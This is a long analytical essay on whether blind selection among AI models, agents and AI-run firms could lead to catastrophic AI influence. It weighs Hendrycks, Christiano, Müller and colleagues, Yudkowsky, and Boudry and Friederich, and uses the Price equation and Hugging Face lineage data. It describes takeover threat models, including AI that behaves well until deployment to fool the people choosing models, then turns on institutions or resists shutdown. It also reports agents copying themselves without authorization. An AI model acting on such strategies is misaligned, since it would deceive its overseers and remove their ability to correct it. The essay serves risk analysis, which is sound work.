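# Whether blind selection alone could produce catastrophic AI influence

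## Blind selection and the claim made about AI

Natural selection adapts living things to their surroundings without a designer. Individuals differ, offspring take after their parents, and some individuals leave more offspring than others, so the inherited traits that help them do so become more common. This reasoning doesn't depend on genes or even life, and people have applied it to machines since the 1860s. The present-day version concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Companies keep some AI systems running for years and copy them widely, but drop others within months. Particular deployments of a system, such as a customer-service agent at a bank, also differ in how long they last and how widely they are copied, as do organizations that AI systems largely run. If the features that help a system last and spread also move resources and decisions from people to the system, humans might lose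 control of their societies without any person or machine intending it.

The better-known warning about AI rests on "instrumental convergence", the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to survive and gain power because both help with almost any goal. That story has a schemer at its centre. The selection argument does without one, at least at the start. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), is no friend of its conclusion, yet he finds its neglect strange. Selection demonstrably produces selfish and aggressive creatures, he points out, and it works in software as well as in flesh, whereas instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation go together. (Feral AI, in the sense of his title, would copy itself and spread without human control over its reproduction.)

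### Variation, inheritance and unequal copying

Discussions usually start from three conditions that Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out as the skeleton of Darwin's argument. First, individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Second, those differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction. Third, parents' success correlates with that of their offspring, so an advantage passes on. The population changes as long as all three conditions hold.

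Lewontin's account is relevant to machines because it requires so little. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural as well as genetic. He also did not require competition for scarce food. If two strains of bacteria grow in a broth with more nutrient than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. Lewontin applied the same reasoning to molecules, cells and whole populations, not just organisms. He described cancer as selection among the cells of one body, in which fast-dividing cells crowd out the normal ones even though this ruins the body they depend on.

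Later writers refined the list of conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that reproductive success itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, height rises in the next generation, even if tall and short individuals in that generation have equally many offspring. Copies need not be exact. It can be enough that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals picked at random. Variation need not arise by chance, so the conditions can also apply to products that engineers alter on purpose.

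How fast a variant spreads also depends on how often it reproduces. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits in two, but type A does so every day and type B every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, but A doubles daily while B grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. The simplest measure of fitness, the average number of copies a variant leaves in the next generation, does not capture this difference. This is a complication for AI, where a generation (one round of copying and replacement) can be very short or very long. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, a generation is a full cycle of training and deployment. A lineage is a line of systems or organizations that inherit traits from one another, such as a model family.

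### Blind selection, directed selection and planning

In blind selection, some variants persist longer or leave more copies than others, and no one aims for the overall result. In directed selection, which writers on AI also call breeding or domestication, someone controls which variants leave copies and selects for the traits they want. A strategic agent is a person, group or AI that foresees consequences and chooses actions to reach a goal.

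Antibiotic resistance arises through blind selection. A patient takes a drug, most of the bacteria die, and the few that a chance mutation protects go on dividing until their descendants make up the infection. The doctor meant to cure the patient and bacteria have no aims, so nobody intended the resistance, yet medicine has had a hard time containing it.

Lewontin describes a simpler parallel in a test tube. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a molecule that can carry hereditary information, with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. Ordinary molecules and one of the mutants both doubled every minute. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, ordinary molecules took 4.1 minutes to double, while the mutant, which was resistant, took 2.0. At those rates, an hour of unrestricted growth would multiply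 the ratio of resistant to ordinary molecules by about 42,000.

Dog breeding works by the same process of selection, except that the breeder decides which animals mate and has a picture of the dog she wants. An essay published by Human Progress argues that most breeds are meek and friendly because breeders ruthlessly selected against aggression over millennia. The essay grants that artificial selection is in many ways indistinguishable from natural selection, but maintains that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. The reassurance this offers depends on breeders controlling reproduction and being able to see the trait they want to remove.

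A planned coup needs no selection. A few officers choose a night, agree on who will take the broadcasting station and who the airport, and keep quiet until then. Their actions fit together because they follow one plan, and the plan can work the first time anyone tries it. They can also accept a loss now for a gain later. Blind selection cannot do this, because a variant that fares worse today leaves fewer copies, however well it might have done in ten generations.

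These categories can overlap. A breeder is a strategic agent who uses selection as a tool, and blind selection can produce strategic agents, as it did with humans.

### When nobody chooses the total

Selection in markets is harder to classify as blind or deliberate than selection in bacteria or dogs. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the example of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer began with a large advantage because certain websites required it and users could not remove it. But pages broke, the browser got a reputation for being slow and insecure, and people stopped using it. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and shifted to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Each user had chosen a browser deliberately, but none had been choosing to have rival companies build their browsers on the same technology.

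Hendrycks describes a similar path for AI. A company lets an AI system write its advertisements and carefully checks the output. After a year without corrections, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. Later it gives the system open-ended goals, and then access to a bank account. Companies that hold back lose ground to those that do not. There was a sensible reason for each step, but no one decided that companies in general should stop supervising AI.

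Biology gives little reason to treat human choice as special when deciding whether selection is blind. Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and that many cases of natural selection involve preference and choice. A peahen, for example, chooses a mate without designing the peacock's tail. Boudry and Friederich examine Hendrycks's argument sceptically in *The Selfish Machine*. Customers have foresight, unlike droughts and other natural pressures, and most of them want software that obeys. A market may therefore select for obedience much as a breeder would.

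*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A market has features of both, since humans do the copying but no one sets the overall criterion.

Part of the disagreement goes away if one asks whether selection is blind for a particular trait, rather than for the market as a whole. Buyers who compare price and accuracy direct selection on those two traits. If the cheap, accurate systems also happen to be the hardest to replace, the same purchases blindly spread that trait too. That leaves the factual question of how many dangerous traits buyers and regulators would notice and act on.

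### The Price equation

There is a compact way to keep the accounts of any such process. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, introduced his mathematical treatment of selection in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the equation in a form that amounts to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is any numerical trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies an individual leaves divided by the population average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. In the transmission term, E(w · Δz), Δz is the change in the trait from an individual to its copies. The term averages this change over the population,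 giving more weight to individuals that leave more copies. The change in the average trait therefore equals the effect of unequal copying plus the effect of changes to the trait during copying.

Suppose a company's AI system has 100 deployments, and 20 of them carry some trait, such as storing the customer's records in a form that no other system can read. Those 20 leave 1.5 copies each on average, and the other 80 leave one each. The next generation has 30 carriers and 80 others, so the trait's share rises from 20% to 30/110, or 27.3%. The equation gives the same answer when z is 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest. The average number of copies is 1.1, so the carriers' relative fitness is 1.5/1.1, or about 1.364. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.364 − 0.2 = 0.073, a rise of 7.3 percentage points, and the transmission term is zero if copying is faithful. If the advantage lasts, carriers pass half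 the population after four generations and 93% after ten.

Suppose the company then retrains the copies, which removes the trait from some of them. If retraining removes it from 8 of the 30 carriers, 22 carriers remain among 110 deployments, which is 20% again. The break-even point is therefore 8/30, or just under 27%. (Its closeness to the 27.3% above is a coincidence.) If retraining removes the trait from a larger fraction of carriers, the trait's share falls below 20%, even though carriers still leave more copies than other deployments do.

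The break-even point also falls as the trait spreads, because with these fitness values it equals one third of the non-carriers' share. If a company cleaned one copy in five every generation, the trait would climb to 40% and stay there. To eliminate the trait, the company would have to clean more than one copy in three. Copying fidelity, or how closely a successor resembles what it came from, therefore matters as much as the copying advantage.

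The equation is an identity, true by definition, so none of this is a prediction. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. The equation defines selection and separates it from everything else that can change a population.

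Separating selection from transmission matters more for AI than for animals. In genetics, the transmission term usually averages out to zero because DNA is copied so faithfully and mutations arise regardless of their effect on function. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows that culture is different, using a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations in which each learner took songs from five singers of the previous generation. The songs became simpler along almost the same curve under three different sets of rules. In the first, singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random, but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, learners preferred the most elaborate singers, but forgetting outweighed this preference, so the songs got simpler even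 though selection favoured complexity. By the same reasoning, a steady trend towards more influential AI systems would not be enough to show that selection was at work, because developers might just have changed how they train the systems.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems that design their own successors. Humans control each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive. They therefore control selection but not transmission, because they do not control what successors a program designs.

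### Where the idea comes from

Samuel Butler argued in an 1863 letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, and that people were creating their own successors by improving machines. The letter was titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Butler expected humans to live comfortably, like well-kept horses and dogs, because the machines would still need people to build and repair them. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

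Farmer and Belin (1990) applied the idea to computers in *Artificial Life*, a Los Alamos report published in a book the next year. They thought economic incentives made self-reproducing artificial organisms unavoidable. Humans would at first redesign these organisms for commercial purposes, and the organisms might later modify themselves. Their most frightening case was self-reproducing weapons, which people might be unable to dismantle if they changed their minds.

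In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano shifted attention from reproduction to trial and error, both in AI training and in the wider economy. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, later made the Darwinian argument explicit by applying Lewontin's conditions to AI systems that compete for adoption.

### Losing control, with and without a strategist

Catastrophic influence means AI influence so large and lasting that humans can no longer correct the course of their societies. Heavy use of AI and mass unemployment do not qualify so long as voters, courts or owners could still change the arrangement. Christiano describes one scenario in which people gradually "lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory" without any dramatic event. In another, leaders keep their titles but find one day that automated armies and bureaucracies ignore their orders.

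The definition requires neither suffering nor extinction. Butler's contented, domesticated humans would satisfy it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), however, models interacting human and AI populations in which humans can die out once AI systems can recover from failures and expand without human help.

The claim that selection *alone* could produce catastrophic AI influence is ambiguous. On what may be called the no-strategist reading, no human or AI ever plans the loss of human control. Systems with influence-gaining traits spread, each through some narrow behaviour, until people are no longer in control. Christiano's gradual story fits this reading, in which trial and error makes society very good at hitting targets that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime, while human intentions about anything else matter less and less. Lo and Zhao's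 model requires only behaviour that becomes common because it supports replication, not an AI that reasons about human welfare. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke reaches its next host this way without intending anything.

On the evolved-strategist reading, "alone" means that nobody created the strategist on purpose. Selection produces it, and its planning then leads to catastrophe. Christiano's other story follows this pattern. Training tests enormous numbers of ways of behaving, some of which come from systems that understand the world and seek influence. These systems score well because good performance is itself a way to gain influence. They spread, behave usefully for as long as that serves their aims, and turn on existing institutions once recovery has become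 impossible.

Parts of Hendrycks's argument support each reading. It helps to distinguish the two because evidence against one may not count against the other. Proof that blind selection cannot organize thousands of separate systems into a joint takeover would seriously weaken the no-strategist reading but barely affect the evolved-strategist reading, since planners can organize themselves. An AI caught plotting supports neither reading unless selection produced the plotter, so a system that plots because a malicious user told it to is not evidence for either.

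### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems and AI-run organizations form populations with heritable differences.
2. Nobody steers the selection among them toward human interests.
3. That selection favours influence-gaining traits: heritable features that move resources or decisions from humans to the system that has them, whether or not anyone intended it.
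4. It works fast enough to matter.
5. Its effects add up without a common plan.
6. Humans do not reverse it.

If all six premises hold, blind selection causes AI to acquire catastrophic influence. Lewontin's conditions support less of this argument than its defenders sometimes suggest. A population that meets them will change, but the trait that spreads may be low price or politeness. Only the third premise connects the spread of a trait with power over people, and that premise needs separate evidence.

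"Fast enough" in the fourth premise means fast relative to how quickly people redesign their systems and institutions. In the worked example, the trait took four generations to reach a majority. Four generations could take a few weeks if each one is a copied set of instructions for an AI agent, or several years if each one is a new frontier model.

The second and sixth premises look alike, but the second can be true while the sixth is false. Steering affects which systems spread, while reversal means taking power back from systems that have already spread. A society might neglect steering for years and still manage reversal once the damage became obvious. The argument relies on the fifth premise much more heavily under one reading of "alone" than under the other. Without any strategist, the influence of many rival systems has to add up to a general loss of human control instead of cancelling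 out. With evolved strategists, the effects need to accumulate only until capable planners exist, who can then supply a common plan and resist human attempts at reversal.

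## Whether AI systems and AI-run organizations evolve by selection

The argument's first premise is that AI systems and AI-run organizations form populations with heritable differences. This could be true of some of them and not others, because they reproduce in different ways. A company can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) exactly, but still build its next model largely from scratch. An agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools and some independence, can pass on notes it wrote earlier. A firm is harder to copy than a model or an agent, at least while people staff it.

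### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a detailed biological case for the premise in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They call AI evolvable if its "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". This definition does not require a model to reproduce as a whole. A training method, for example, could spread from one laboratory to another even as the models it produces are replaced.

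The conditions are close to Lewontin's, but success means something different. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* (The Brighter Side of News) explains that, for an AI system, success can mean that people reuse, fine-tune, deploy or recombine one version more than others because it performs better. *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) considers much the same conditions and concludes that today's models already meet them. That seems right, but the same article notes that evolution also shapes languages, so meeting the conditions is not enough to show that AI systems would seize power.

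Müller and colleagues themselves see two thresholds that AI has yet to cross. People still do the work of maintaining AI systems, and developers' deployment policies still keep evolution from becoming open-ended, in the sense of producing new forms indefinitely. (Whether those developers resemble breeders in full control is where Boudry and Friederich disagree with them.)

Müller and colleagues compare inheritance in AI systems with inheritance in bacteria. A bacterium can acquire an antibiotic resistance gene from a quite different lineage instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. Software has several counterparts, according to The Brighter Side of News. Developers can move an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour, or merge the weights of separate models. A language model could also work out which function would help it persist,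 search public code for it, and build it in. Müller and colleagues also draw a parallel with cancer, since tumours use developmental programs already in the body's genome.

If parts move sideways like this, retiring a model does not necessarily remove its traits from the population, because its adapters, prompts or code may already be in use in an unrelated system. A lineage also gains little lasting advantage from a useful part that its rivals can quickly copy, so the part may spread widely while no particular lineage comes out ahead. The comparison with bacteria is limited, because bacteria exchange genes without anyone's approval, whereas a developer usually decides which adapter to install.

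Müller and colleagues also argue that AI could become dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives their example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. They add that AI and people share resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert some that people need to survive. Boudry, who thinks the threat is more distant, agrees in Quillette that the debate focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. The rabies example does show that a manipulator can be much simpler than its victim. But it is weak evidence about how soon AI could become dangerous, because the virus evolved this ability over a long history of reproducing in mammals. The argument about resources assumes a system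 that already reproduces by itself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization, though not yet as a result of evolution.

### Models and their descendants

A frontier model is one set of weights that runs on many machines at once. The running copies are identical, so selection cannot favor one over another. Versions do differ, in their design, their training data and their developers' methods. When a company trains a successor from scratch, the old weights do not carry over. The successor inherits code, data and ways of working, which the engineers revise on purpose. Two generations may resemble each other closely, but no fixed text passes from one to the other as DNA does.

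Death is just as loosely defined. A company can withdraw a model from service and keep the weights, and a model with published weights lasts as long as anyone has the file. In the Price equation, a stored model that nobody runs or builds on has no successors. That amounts to death unless someone revives it, so such a model is perhaps better described as dormant than dead.

Inheritance is much stricter in fine-tuning, where a developer trains finished weights a little further on new examples. *Inherited Weights* (2026) observes that this commonly changes only a small fraction of the information in a model's parameters. The fine-tuned model keeps the base model's knowledge, associations, cultural defaults and tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces the model can process. It may keep traits that inspection doesn't reveal, such as memorized training data or a backdoor, which is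 a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The base model's licence also binds the fine-tuned model. The hidden traits matter most for the selection argument, because a developer cannot decide whether to keep a trait without knowing it is there.

The inheritance is strong enough to leave traces of descent in a model's behaviour. A model tends to assign high probability to text it trained on, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) showed experimentally that a fine-tuned child inherits its parent's fit to the parent's training examples. The paper uses this to estimate which model descends from which without access to the weights, and tests the method on 25 family trees. *LLM DNA* (2025) also compares models by their behaviour, and includes a theorem that descendants remain functionally similar to their parents after fine-tuning, reinforcement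 learning or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The theorem covers only changes within a set bound, so it does not show how much retraining a given trait would survive.

### The family trees on Hugging Face

By far the largest body of evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on the site. Many are tagged with the model they came from, and the researchers used these tags to draw family trees.

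One such tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. The base model had five fine-tuned versions and 13 quantizations as children. Quantizations are compressed copies that store the weights less precisely. Only two of these 18 children had children of their own, both of them fine-tuned versions, and one had many more than the other. Unequal copying like this is easy to find. Some lineages elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

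To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's published description, which lists details such as licence, languages and task, as a stand-in for DNA. They scored how much two descriptions' terms overlapped, giving more weight to rare terms, and compared relatives of various degrees with random pairs. They excluded merges so that every model had a single parent. They also excluded adapters and quantizations, which seldom have descendants.

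Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were more alike than distant ones. Unlike in the usual biological pattern, siblings on Hugging Face resembled each other *more* than they resembled their parent. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would match its parent on 90% of them but match a sibling on only about 81%, because both siblings would have changed. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and tend to go the same way. Some of the resemblance may come from the models' documentation, because siblings share a tag naming their common parent, which the parent itself lacks, and fine-tuning software fills in part of the documentation automatically.

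Individual traits drifted in consistent directions. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence in 14.98% of cases. Laufer and colleagues found a single ordering of the 20 most common licences that accounted for 84% of those changes. It ran broadly from restrictive, commercial licences, such as those on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive licences and licences that require anyone who adapts the model to share their version on the same terms, so some children dropped conditions that their parents' licences imposed. Base models often listed many languages, while their descendants listed a few or only English. There was no comparable drift towards Chinese. The stated task changed in 23% of cases. On average, a parent's documentation was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

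Laufer and colleagues interpret these drifts as responses to environmental pressure, such as a demand for openness that outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement. That is a fair hypothesis about developers, but the drifts are weaker evidence of selection, because a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Finding the selection term would require testing whether models with permissive licences have more children than models with restrictive ones, which a count of licence changes does not measure.

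The study also measured models' descriptions rather than their weights, and it covers only relationships that developers recorded. Two sizes of the same model from the Chinese Qwen family count as unrelated if the developer released each as a base model. Labels can also be wrong. A child model's label may give a new licence when the old one still legally binds it, or list only English when the model retains most of what its parent learned of other languages. The labels therefore probably change faster than the models do. The premise still seems sound for fine-tuned models, because they vary, leave very unequal numbers of descendants, and pass on their traits to them.

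### Agents that pass on prompts, memories and skills

Variation is even easier to produce in the material around a model. An agent's behaviour depends partly on its weights and partly on its standing instructions, stored memories, tools and "skills", which are saved procedures for particular jobs. A person or a program can copy the agent by starting another instance with the same files. The text is copied exactly, but the copy may behave differently if it runs on a different model, and the behaviour of two copies diverges as they accumulate different memories.

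An agent can also pass on what it has learned, which animals cannot do through their genes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, distinguish Darwinian evolution, in which each individual's inherited behaviour stays fixed, from Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals learn and pass their improvements to the next generation. An agent whose saved memory becomes the starting point for new agents is Lamarckian. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run.

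A single agent that improves its notes is learning, much as a person does, but it is not yet evolving by selection. Selection begins when several agents with different notes leave different numbers of successors. An agent survives the end of a session if its files remain and someone uses them again. If its operator moves the files to a newer model, the agent's instructions and memories carry on even though every weight has changed. One lineage of prompts might pass through several generations of models this way. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines another form of inheritance, in which parents' AI devices pass their algorithms to their children's devices, so that people and AI evolve as one unit.

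Researchers have already deliberately bred agents and parts of agents. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which The Brighter Side of News lists among the forerunners of evolvable AI, improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, as Lo and Zhao describe it, agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. These systems leave little doubt that prompts and agent code can evolve. Their selection is directed, however, because their builders set the tests that variants must pass.

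Rana and Singh propose checking deployed agents for five properties: creation of new instances without human help; persistence of prompts, memories or tools from one instance to the next; a source of variation; pressure that favours certain variants; and access to an outside environment, such as a browser or cloud computers. They also propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and adapters. These would serve the same purpose for agents as Hugging Face's parent tags do for models. They give no data to support the proposal, and the five properties include no standard for how faithfully a memory or prompt must persist.

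### Yudkowsky's objection about fidelity

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky based an older objection about companies on that standard. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) accepts that companies compete, that they sometimes spin off new ones and that bad ones go bankrupt, but he denies that this amounts to much evolution. He argues that much of a company's character comes from a few leaders, and a chief executive cannot divide in two like a bacterium. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection more than four generations ago have been lost.

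DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. Only then can selection reliably favor a second gene that depends on the first. A complex organ requires many such steps in sequence, and the early changes have to persist while the later ones happen.

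A simple model shows how much depends on fidelity. Let selection raise the average of some trait by one unit in each generation. Let each copy keep a fraction *h* of its parent's difference from the original average, while the rest slips back. If the average stands *x* units above its starting point, then after one more round of selection and copying it stands at

x′ = h(x + 1)

and over time it settles at h/(1 − h). With h = 0.5 the trait never rises more than one unit above its starting point, however long selection continues. With h = 0.8 it stops at four units, which is about the situation Yudkowsky describes. With h = 0.99 it reaches 99.

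The labels on Hugging Face would do badly on this test. If 15% of licences change at each generation and the changes are independent, only about 52% of lineages keep the same licence label through four generations. A trait in the weights may be copied much more faithfully, especially a hidden one that no developer is trying to alter. Fidelity therefore has to be measured trait by trait, because a model family could pass on some traits much more reliably than others.

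Copying can also be too accurate for selection to work. Yudkowsky's second case is a hypothetical nanodevice, a molecular machine that builds copies of itself. Its designers could encrypt the building instructions so that any error scrambled them completely. The surviving devices would then all be identical, leaving selection no variation to act on. The same is true of a thousand servers running the same weights. Deployed systems could therefore evolve only through what operators alter or agents write for themselves.

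Yudkowsky also argues that people create a company's complicated features by thinking, and that bankruptcy only selects among the results. Perfect copying does not answer this objection. Selection alone provides little information. If half of all variants disappear in each round, ten rounds can single out one variant in 1,024. That is enough to make a rare design dominant, but far too little to create a complicated design from scratch.

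One commenter on the post replied that sorting could be enough to do harm. In the commenter's example, nanodevices have a built-in circuit that stops them from copying themselves indefinitely. A single mutation breaks the circuit in one device, and its descendants then multiply without limit. Selection has acted only once and has built nothing new. The reply also applies to AI, where engineers and training already supply complicated abilities. An influence-gaining trait might arise as a by-product of ordinary product design, and selection would only have to make it common. Yudkowsky's objection is still a strong one against any story in which competition between firms slowly assembles a strategic agent out of simple parts. It doesn't apply to Christiano's version, in which training assembles the agent.

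In another exchange under the post, one reader suggested that successful ideas spread between companies without anything like biological reproduction. A second reader answered that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, even after advocates had promoted it for decades. Firms can copy one another, but people may be slow to learn even what clearly works.

### Copying a firm whole

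The fidelity objection depends on companies being made up of people, so it weakens if AIs replace those people. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025), a podcaster who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. He starts with a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the descendants of one superbly run corporation have not replaced all the others. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, whom nobody can copy like strands of DNA.

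Patel argues that an owner with AI staff could copy a whole proven team, including its members' judgment, their unwritten knowledge and the way their skills fit together. The same team could work on a thousand projects at once. If one AI manager were especially good at starting hardware companies, the owner could use a hundred copies in different industries. Such firms would differ in their mix of models, division of labour, records and rules for spending money. A copy would be a new firm or division that started with all of these, so *h* for its working habits might be close to one.

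Copying an AI-run firm would still not reproduce everything that makes it successful. A duplicate of a bank would not receive the original's depositors, licence or buildings. Property law would also restrict copying. Patel expects the essence of such a firm to become its intellectual property, which a rival could not take without theft. If so, the owner would largely control who may copy the firm. Bankruptcy might not end a firm, since a buyer could restart the whole organization from its files.

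Patel also describes forces that would shrink the population. He expects a central AI to send out specialized copies of itself and later absorb what they have learned. The more often copies pool their knowledge, the fewer lasting differences remain among them. He also asks why other firms would exist if one firm could create any team it needed. He does not think a single giant is inevitable, because a firm that grows too large may lose touch with what customers want, and profit and loss in a market correct that. But if one did emerge, selection between firms would end. Departments might still compete for money and computing power, but this would be directed selection, because the firm's own management would decide who gets more.

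Patel gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work. He is writing about AI that can do almost anything a person can, and he names no existing company of this kind. Large organizations of agents did exist in 2026, though with narrower purposes. Lo and Zhao describe the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran together in September to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on promising results. They found the solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into a form that a computer could check. There was therefore variation and inheritance inside this organization. But the team had a single assignment and did not have to win customers, and Lo and Zhao do not describe one such team giving rise to another.

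The evidence for the premise is much weaker for AI-run firms than for fine-tuned models, whose descent anyone can trace on a public website. For firms, the evidence is mainly an argument that accurate copying would be possible. A test would need an AI-run company and a copy of it, with records of how much of the original's conduct the copy kept.

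## Whether human choice keeps the selection from being blind

Dairy cattle vary, take after their parents and leave unequal numbers of calves, so they evolve by selection, just as fine-tuned models do. Nobody expects cattle to seize power, because farmers decide which animals breed. The argument's second premise is that no one steers the selection of AI towards human interests in this way. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argued against this premise in the journal Philosophical Studies in 2025. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in their paper on evolvable AI, and Boudry has since continued the debate with them in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) and on Substack.

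### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems can satisfy Lewontin's three conditions, but they think this shows little because many other things can too. They turn to a later book by Godfrey-Smith, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith imagines a space in which each dimension is one way a population can resemble or differ from the textbook case. Most animals fall near one corner, and he calls such cases paradigmatic. Slime moulds, empires and most computer viruses are further from that corner, among the marginal cases.

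One dimension is copying fidelity, and most computer viruses are marginal cases because their copies don't vary at all. Another is reproductive specialization. In an animal, only the egg and sperm cells pass anything on. A slime mould has no such clear division, and neither does a language model, since any copy of its weights can start a new lineage.

A "fitness landscape" is a map of every possible design, with the height of the ground showing how well each design reproduces. The landscape is smooth if a small change in design makes a small change in success, so that a population can climb by short steps. If the ground is full of cliffs, a small change is often ruinous and the population gets stuck. A separate measure is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck or position. A model that spread only because its maker already supplied every office with software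 would score low on it.

Boudry and Friederich add some ways in which technological evolution differs from biological evolution. Engineers borrow parts from other lineages, which blurs the lines of descent and, in their view, weakens selection. Engineers also replace whole designs in one step, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small genetic changes. The difference they care about most is that an intelligent agent can direct the process, by choosing which variations to try or which to keep. They regard the second choice as more consequential, because even random variation leads to quite different results when a person with foresight selects among the variants.

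Only this last dimension concerns whether humans are in charge. Shared code and sudden redesigns make AI less like a biological population without making it safer.

### The argument from domestication

Darwin introduced natural selection to his readers by first describing how people breed animals. He called selection "methodical" when the breeder has a goal, and "unconscious" when people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Natural selection produces the same kind of change without people.

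Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI clearly domesticated. They note that the usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats only partly meet it, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems meet it easily, because humans control how new ones are made. GPT-5 did not arise from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild.

On their reading, Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, but then predicts selfishness, which there is reason to expect only where selection is blind. Whether breeding counts as natural selection is a matter of terminology and doesn't change which traits it favors. People seldom breed dogs that bite, for example. Similarly, if companies weed out AI systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, those traits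 make a system less likely to be reproduced.

Boudry and Friederich note that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could control every copy of an AI system and select the most lethal, much as some breeders bred dogs to fight.

An AI that understood how people were choosing among models, and that already cared about its own survival, could fool them by behaving well until release. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system would subvert its own domestication, but they object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. In a properly Darwinian version, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. Their objection works well against the claim that selection creates schemers from nothing, but less well against the possibility that training occasionally produces a schemer by accident and the people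 choosing among models fail to spot it.

Their reassurance is conditional in any case. If AI systems reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to strive for dominance and resist being switched off. They borrow an image from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled "Robotic Park" where millions of robots fight over a factory and the winners get to print offspring. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of his Quillette essay, goes further and finds it plausible that some AI will go feral eventually, through an accident or through malice. (One of his readers thinks this began in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, but that interpretation is disputed.)

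Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI capable of improving itself would undergo blind selection, since it would plan its own evolution. They may be right, but AI that directed its evolution for its own purposes would be no safer for people than AI whose evolution nobody directed.

### Many breeders and many stages

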